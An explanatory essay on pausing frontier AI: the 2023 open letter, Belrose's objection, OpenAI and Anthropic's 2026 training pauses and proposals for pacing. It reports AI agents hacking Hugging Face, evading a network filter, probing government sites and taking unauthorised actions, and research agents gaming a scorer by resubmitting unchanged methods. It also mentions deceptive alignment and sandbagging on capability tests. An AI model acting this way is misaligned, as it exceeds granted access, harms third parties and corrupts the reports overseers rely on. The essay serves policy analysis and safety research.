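# How objections to pausing frontier AI depend on the pause's design and enforcement

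## What a pause can restrict, and the objections raised against it

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary or open-ended halt to developing AI systems more capable than a stated level. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. Supporters of a pause fear that more capable systems could escape human control, help someone make a biological weapon or give a few people unprecedented power. They want time for safety research and for governments to prepare. Many critics share these fears but raise the backfire objection, that a pause would increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

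*Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post surveying a 2023 debate on pausing AI hosted by the Center for Effective Altruism, reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but that they disagreed on what a pause was, whether one was possible and whether it would help. By the autumn of 2026, after incidents in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for regulation to slow the training of new models, though Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

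### Compute, training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights; frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on enormous amounts of data, measuring how wrong its output is and adjusting the weights slightly. Post-training is further training that turns the raw model into a usable assistant and can add skills. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a user's question.

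All of this takes compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. People count it in chips, or in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a job takes. A training run's total FLOP is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the run's length in seconds. Half as many chips running twice as long reach the same total, so a small hidden cluster can reach the same total as a larger one, but takes longer.

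Training a frontier model takes a large number of chips. According to *Building the Pause Button*, a page by the advocacy group PauseAI, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia chips at $10,000 each, or $250 million of hardware. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips.

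Models also improve without more compute, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations (FLOP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the requirement falls to a ninth after two years and 1/243 after five, so a job that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 400 of the same chips in five years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Owners with spare chips can also get better answers from an existing model by spending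 more compute on each answer at inference, as "reasoning" models do.

Diffusion is the progress a follower gains from the leader's work through published methods, theft of weights or code, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). IFP, a Washington think tank, wants US agencies to help companies counter distillation of their models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that when the leader pauses, its followers also slow down because they have less to copy.

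### Four choices that define a pause

David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, complained that it means little to agree or disagree with a policy that has no details. The details that matter most are who the pause binds, what it restricts, how anyone checks and enforces it, and how it begins and ends.

A pause may bind one company. According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that their company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The slowdown did not bind any other company. A government can bind every company on its territory. A pause by one company or country while its rivals continue is a unilateral pause. A verified halt binds all the major powers and includes inspections or technical checks that would reveal cheating. Manheim argues in *What’s in a Pause?*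 (2023) that only multilateral agreements are worth discussing, because a lone announcement is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers.

Pauses usually target large training runs. A training-only pause stops these runs but leaves chip production and research unrestricted, while a stricter design also limits chip production or bans research into better algorithms. Some designs restrict the use of AI to do AI research, which companies increasingly rely on and which could become self-reinforcing as each model helps to build the next. AI Futures Project, for instance, suggests that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for such work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, point out that a ban on training does not cover a dangerous model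 that already exists, so the rules must also restrict inference.

Whatever a pause restricts, someone must set the threshold. A limit in FLOP is simple to state, but it is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. A limit on measured capability is more closely related to that danger, but a company might train its models to underperform on the test.

Checking compliance is easiest inside one country, where auditors can work within the companies and employees can report violations. For checks between states that distrust each other, most proposals start with the chips, because so few firms can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. Tracking new chips from the factory therefore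 looks considerably easier than finding those already sold, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must still tell permitted inference from prohibited training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that such checks work only on monitored chips, so they would miss a secret data centre. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated shipment tracking and data-centre inspections as ready. They judged that chips limited to inference needed significant work and that remote location checks through a chip's own hardware had no working prototype.

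Enforcement is the response to a violation found by a check. Within a country, it can mean prosecution. Against projects abroad, it can mean export controls, sanctions or, in some proposals, sabotage. A voluntary pause may have neither checks nor penalties.

A pause can start at once or wait for a trigger. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical" pause that starts just before dangerous AI arrives and lasts as long as the leader's head start allows. The reason for waiting is that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) goes better with advanced models to study. But possibly nobody will know when dangerous AI is about to arrive. Scher and colleagues cite this uncertainty as a reason to stop early, and add that chips spread and become harder to track with every year of waiting.

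Exit conditions are the stated tests or dates that end a pause. The hardwired pause, proposed in October 2026, would last about ten years. Manheim would set no end date and would relax the rules for one type of system at a time, as safety experts agreed that it was safe enough.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged developers to accept common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The limits would hold until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not specify what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

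### The objections

Ten objections recur in the debate. Two concern people the pause does not reach. *Rival catch-up* is the objection that those who do not pause will close the gap or take the lead. Its force depends on how much the lead matters, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of governments like China's. *Displacement* is the objection that development will move to secret projects or to countries with looser rules. Critics expect the researchers who care least about safety to move first, or to stay in their own country and work remotely for a foreign laboratory.

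*Compute overhang* is the stock of chips that builds up unused for training during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Critics fear this jump because gradual progress lets people find faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. AI Futures Project, which favours pacing, calls such idle compute "dry tinder". Another objection concerns *algorithmic progress under a cap*. If the rules limit compute but training methods keep improving, the permitted amount trains a more capable model each year of the pause. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that people could eventually train frontier-level models on laptops, which no regulator could plausibly monitor.

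*Stalled safety research* is the objection that a pause would hold back the safety researchers it is meant to help. They learn by testing ideas on capable models, and under a pause they would have only existing ones. Some critics add that requiring government approval for safety experiments, in case they also made models more capable, would itself cause delay.

A *secret breakout* is a hidden advance in capability by a party that has agreed to pause. The danger depends on the response window, which is the time a compliant party has to detect the breakout and act before the cheating party overtakes it. Arms-control negotiators know this problem well, and the LessWrong post *AI Breakout Time* takes the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent for designing a pause that addresses it.

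Critics also worry about the institutions a pause would create, and one objection is that the pause would never end. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulation so strict that nuclear plant construction nearly stopped for decades. He thought an indefinite pause would either collapse and release its overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to last.

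The objection about *dangerous enforcement powers* is that an authority able to find every chip and track every researcher could use those powers for repression or start a war over a suspected violation. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their proposed treaty, including the tracking of researchers, could serve authoritarian ends.

The *cost of delay* is the good that more capable systems would have done in the meantime, for example in medicine or economic growth. Some people also include catastrophes that those systems might have prevented. Astral Codex Ten put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but put the chance of civilisational death or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50%.

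*Non-adoption* is the objection that governments would never agree to a pause, or would soon drop it. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers behind the hardwired pause acknowledge that the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other, so a pause that is feasible in principle might not last.

### The policy as written and the policy likely to be enacted

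Critics sometimes object to a proposal as written and sometimes to what they expect politicians to make of it. Those who object to the proposal as written expect harm even if everyone adopts and obeys it. For example, the open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training but did not call for limits on chip manufacturing. Even if every laboratory had complied, chips would have kept improving and accumulating, creating an overhang.

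Some critics accept that the full proposal might work but predict that a weaker version would be enacted instead. If a treaty were drafted to bind every major power, for example, a critic may object that only a few Western governments would sign it and that China would then catch up. Nora Belrose argued along these lines in 2023, and the harms that Astral Codex Ten quotes from her essay depend on some countries staying out.

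The same objection can concern either a pause's terms or whether governments will adopt and follow them, depending on the design. If the United States pauses alone, the objection that rivals will catch up concerns the policy's terms, because they leave China free to continue. Against a global treaty, the same objection is a prediction that some governments won't sign or comply. Defenders can answer the first version by changing the design, for example by adding limits on chips. Answering the second takes evidence about what governments sign and keep to, and a better draft may do little to settle it. Participants in the 2023 debate often talked past each other on this point, and Manheim came away thinking that many opponents had opposed something different from what supporters wanted to propose.

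### Six designs

The designs below run from a voluntary request to a treaty with inspectors:

- The open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their own work in 2026, on their own decision, after security incidents.
- A pause by the United States alone would have Washington order American companies to stop or slow down, with auditors checking their use of compute.
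- The hardwired pause would stop frontier training for about ten years by replacing today's AI chips with chips that run approved models and cannot practically train new ones.
- The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs, monitor AI chips and restrict research on better algorithms in every country it can reach.
- AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its authors mean as a recommendation, has the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 while data-centre construction continues.

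## The open letter of March 2023, a voluntary six-month halt to training

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for an immediate halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The halt should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

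The letter did not define "more powerful" or give a way to verify the halt. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested a limit on training compute, which most researchers then considered a good proxy for a model's power. But OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have known the exact limit.

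The halt would have affected only a small part of an AI company's work. The institute said it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. A company could have complied fully while selling GPT-4, looking for better algorithms and buying chips to use after the halt. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They also wanted developers to redirect their research towards making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. The institute admitted that the wider reforms it wanted, such as new regulators, would take longer than six months. Its precedent was recombinant DNA research, where scientists halted experiments until the Asilomar conference of 1975 had set rules for them.

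No leading laboratory paused training, and no government imposed a moratorium. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, a new family of models. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that his company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he rejected a pause of fixed length. Elon Musk signed the letter, and DW reported that the EU's transparency register listed him as the institute's main funder. In July he launched his own AI company, xAI. Without a pause, there was no test of whether safety research would have stalled, and the two sides argued from the field's history and from what they expected to learn from stronger models.

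### Belrose's argument from feedback

The fullest case that alignment research would have stalled came from Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She notes that nobody gets a complex system right the first time. Engineers fix software bugs and design flaws in cars by watching the product work, correcting it and watching again. AI developers work the same way, and they have an advantage over parents and animal trainers because they can read and change every weight in the network. But they need a working system to watch, and under the letter's terms GPT-4 would have been the best model anyone could test ideas on.

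Belrose thought that developers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", meaning it mostly tried to do what people wanted. She did not count jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) as evidence against this, because well-meaning people can be tricked too. If GPT-4 had few alignment faults left, researchers limited to studying it during a pause would have little to learn.

She also argued that alignment work and capability work are almost inseparable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, made language models both safer and more useful as assistants. Belrose concluded that a government cannot freeze one kind of research and expect the other to flourish, while some people conclude instead that such methods are not real alignment advances.

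Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose system to study, and they worked on theory, philosophical argument and occasional toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which led the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. Russell's "assistance games", in which a machine must learn what its user wants, have had little effect on how developers build modern systems. In Belrose's view this work may even have done harm, by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave. She called the period the last "pause" and predicted that a new one would bring another "winter", in which progress stalls and plausible but false speculation becomes orthodoxy because no experiment refutes it. When readers objected, she clarified that she expected research to become considerably worse, but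 not literally to return to pure theory.

Separately from this argument, she predicted that a pause would lead to illegal laboratories and a compute overhang, and she thought it would be a mistake even if it helped alignment research.

### Replies to Belrose

Very few people worked on alignment before 2020, which could explain the slow progress even if models had been available. One commenter on the essay added that MIRI always considered alignment extremely hard. If MIRI was right, its theoretical work was likely to fail, and that failure is no evidence that today's experimental methods will succeed.

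Other readers replied that researchers had barely begun to study the models they had. One guessed that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of empirical work. Even if that estimate were several times too high, it would leave enough work for six months. Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety research, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that people could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment by studying the best models of the day. GPT-4 was also brand new, and researchers outside OpenAI did not have its weights, which they would need for the methods that Belrose considered most powerful. The objection is therefore weak against the letter as written.

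The objection is stronger against a halt of many years at the same level. Some of Belrose's critics worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal, and thought it might appear only in systems more capable than GPT-4. If so, Belrose is right that researchers confined to GPT-4 could not study it directly, but building a stronger model to look for it might itself be dangerous. One critic accepted that working with frontier models was probably the most efficient way to gather evidence but doubted that it was safe. Belrose answered that people need some positive reason to expect a fundamentally new danger, since otherwise "anyone can come up with any nonsense they like". Both agreed that confining researchers to weaker models would slow some research, but they disagreed about whether the extra evidence was worth the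 risk.

A pause can also require safety work, so that it moves people and money into the field. The letter's signatories asked for this but had no means of enforcing it. In a small recent example, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model in late 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities moved to safety, security and monitoring teams during the delay. It is too early to tell how much research this produced, but the shift is the opposite of a "winter".

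### Stronger models as safety researchers

Belrose mentioned in passing that developers could use a well-tested generation of AI to help align the next. By 2026 this had become practical, because models could run alignment experiments themselves. That year Anthropic gave AI agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

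A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. The researchers asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief), power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The researchers did not let the agents copy a stronger model's behaviour into the small one.

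The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. The agents worked on three to five tests for each fault and tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which is zero if any one test fails to improve. Another test, hidden from the agents, measured whether the improvement carried over.

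According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The chosen methods also worked on the unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' best method closed 85%, though the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

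Anthropic disclosed in an appendix that the repaired models also scored lower at following instructions in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost capability missed this because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

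The study supports both sides of the 2023 argument. The models being repaired had two to seven billion parameters, far fewer than any frontier model, but still had plenty of faults to fix. Some, such as deception and sycophancy, are alignment failures even by Belrose's narrow definition. A halt at GPT-4's level would still have allowed all these models and the larger ones on which the methods also worked. But the agents that did the repairs ran on a model far more capable than GPT-4, so a permanent halt from 2023 would have left safety researchers without them.

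In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues reversed the roles and had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. If this result holds up, developers may not need a stronger model to align the one they have, and a pause would not deprive them of that help. But the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many tests. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score, which probably favours its result over the released model's.

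Chen and colleagues acknowledge limits to this. Agents can only improve what someone can measure, and some failures have no test because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. This is close to Belrose's worry, since researchers who never see a more capable model cannot write tests for its particular faults. Chen and colleagues' paper also contains an argument for slowing down. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

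Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that developers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the safety research. He thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, the letter's six-month pause was far too short, and that was a greater weakness than any damage to research.

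### Capability level, access and compute for safety

How much a pause holds back safety research depends first on the level of AI capability at which it takes effect. A permanent halt at GPT-4's level would have deprived researchers of the automated help described above, which a halt at the level of late 2026 would preserve. This favours designs that take effect later, such as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* or the surgical pause, but they risk doing so too late. Even in 2023, Karnofsky could not rule out catastrophic risks from a modest increase in scale.

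The second condition is that safety researchers can use the strongest models that exist. A training-only pause allows this by default, whether it binds one company, one country or the world. Rules on inference need an explicit exception. Anthropic has written one into its own policy. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but it may use it for alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety. This is a serious problem for any such exception because, as Belrose points out, the two kinds of research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. An outside body could review doubtful projects, but that would bring the approval delays that critics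 of a pause predict.

Finally, researchers need compute and permission to train on it. Today's experiments use little compute. In the August study, 150 attempts at 30 minutes each come to 75 hours of training on one chip for each fault, and five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost under $1,000. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took at least 290 million chip-hours. A cap on large training runs, like the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, would therefore allow most experiments like those in the August study. The treaty's restrictions on algorithm research are a bigger obstacle, because the agents were searching for better training methods. Under the hardwired pause, chips that cannot practically train new models may also be unable to retrain existing ones for safety, unless the designers set aside some ordinary chips for the purpose. That reserve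 would probably have to grow, since the failures that Chen and colleagues expect to matter most in future models may need many runs lasting days.

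## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

No leading laboratory paused training in response to the 2023 open letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI paused in August and again in September. Anthropic paused in the summer and then delayed a large run planned for November. No law or agreement required these pauses, so each company risked letting its rivals catch up. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that no company should be expected to take that risk alone.

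### Promises to stop only if others stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for training and releasing models. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic thus accepted the objection that a pause could let rivals catch up.

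In June, Anthropic proposed a conditional pause, in which a laboratory stops only if others verifiably stop too. It warned in *When AI Builds Itself* that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years, and it wanted the leading laboratories to be able to slow down together before then. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims.

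Two laboratories that are about level might both prefer slowing down together to racing, but the worst outcome for each would be to stop while the other carried on. If each promised to stop only once it could see that the other had stopped, neither could end up in that position. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed a related scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails.

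A conditional promise to pause depends on verifying that others have stopped, and it lapses if one important competitor refuses. Anthropic wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and it acknowledged that AI training would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The promise also placed little constraint on Anthropic while others continued. On 9 June, five days after making it, the company released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which was consistent with the proposal because nobody else had stopped. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead.

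In July, 1,386 employees of the leading companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a pause possible, but they did not ask for a pause itself. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

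*The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports one criticism, that the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed the statement but also wanted laboratories to start designing pacing mechanisms before the government got involved. Within weeks, two companies had stopped part of their work on their own.

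### What the companies stopped

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. Reinforcement learning, in which developers give a model tasks and reward successful attempts, produces much of a modern model's skill at long tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

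Anthropic followed at the end of the month. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is narrower. It describes a pause in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises) and a halt to cybersecurity tests by outside parties.

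OpenAI's September pause was much broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Within days OpenAI said it was pausing other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which those models used tools. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns.

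Anthropic's next pause delayed pretraining of its upcoming model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The pause did not follow an incident. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and it is moving more than 100 further employees to security, safeguards and alignment. Smaller research runs continued, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects them to make up for part of the lost time, but far from all of it.

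In all these cases the company itself decided when to restart. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI's non-profit parent must answer for decisions including how quickly to resume training after partial fixes. The newsletter Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, is some indirect evidence for the delay, because it already mentioned one of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The newsletter therefore believes that Anthropic did move something.

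### Whether rivals caught up

In August, around the time of OpenAI's two-week pause, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a test model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, ranked the two models joint first on 7 September, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). The index showed no sign that either company had lost its position because of the summer pauses.

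The 2026 pauses were a weak test of whether pausing helps rivals. The two leading companies paused some training in the same summer, so neither gave the other a clear chance to pull ahead. Both pauses also came when the models in development were almost ready for release.

OpenAI's broader pause in September gives the objection more support. OpenAI shelved the model it had planned to release in October, while Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents. In September, two months before Google claimed that ranking, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that he expected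 other companies to struggle to catch OpenAI and Anthropic.

That does not mean the pause caused Google's rise. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train, so Gemini 4, on sale in November, was probably in training well before OpenAI stopped, and Google would have released it anyway. The pause may have weakened the competition that Gemini 4 faced, but OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, so it might have missed an October release even if all other training had continued. OpenAI's pause does not explain Anthropic's rise in the same period either, because Claude Opus 5.5, which took the lead on Artificial Analysis' main index, came out on 22 September, before the pause could have affected it.

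NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it bore a "real competitive cost". OpenAI had a reason to stress this cost, because it was arguing for standards that would also bind its rivals.

Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic's six-week delay equals almost half of the largest lead a US company is likely to have over another, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August equals about 15%. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese company.

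These figures assume that the next model arrives six weeks late and that rivals keep their pace. The smaller experiments that Anthropic continued should reduce the loss, since the delayed run can use any better methods they produce. But a delay of the same length now loses more progress than it used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. A leading company can withstand one delay of this length, but two in succession could use up a three-month lead.

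The delayed model was due to start pretraining in November and will not go on sale until months after January, so any loss of competitive position will appear only during 2027. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

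The clearest admission of a loss concerns a delayed release rather than a pause in training. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, giving limited access only to selected organisations that were fixing security flaws. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By September, Anthropic was again level with OpenAI or ahead of it. A company can therefore lose some of its lead without falling behind for good, at least when it keeps training in the meantime.

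This record is weak evidence for supporters of a pause. The two companies chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again, and they kept selling their existing models. A company is more likely to pause when it expects to lose little by it, so these pauses probably understate what a company would lose in a compulsory one. None lasted long enough for a rival to train a new generation of models from start to finish. The record is weak evidence for opponents too, because the one apparent case of a rival catching up, Google's, has a simpler explanation. It supports only the conclusion that a leading company can stop part of its training for a few weeks and stay near the front.

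Amodei wants far more than six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay, published in September, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. A company that slowed down by a year alone would give up several times its likely lead, so the objection is strong against a unilateral pause of that length.

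### Rules for every laboratory

Amodei responded by proposing to bind competitors as well. He called his approach "pacing" and stressed that it did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His September plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

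The evaluators matter most for the conditional pause, because they could tell each company whether its rivals had slowed down. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for others, and that Altman promised to do the same. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

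Agreements on speed also raise a legal problem, because competition law is an obstacle when rivals agree to hold back their products. Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support, but Altman replied that laboratories need not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a step is acceptably safe, before any reinforcement-learning run likely to make a model much more capable. A company can write a safety case alone, but doing so gives it no information about its rivals.

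By the end of November, Amodei was calling for legislation, since he did not think voluntary measures would bring every company along. He proposed five elements for a US law:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it, before using it internally and before selling it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one.
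- Embedded evaluators would check safety practices from inside each company.
- A speed limit would keep companies from using a new frontier model to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit. Amodei wants everyone to wait four to six times longer, which is about as long as the gap between leading US companies. That may be why Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait alone. If every US laboratory had to wait, none would gain on another by ignoring the rule. The wait would still slow each of them somewhat, and it would not slow a laboratory outside the law's reach.

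Critics object that such rules could protect the companies that asked for them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued on Freedom Bunker, much as Mueller had in June, that rules only firms with large legal teams can satisfy would let incumbents shut out newcomers. He also pointed out that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

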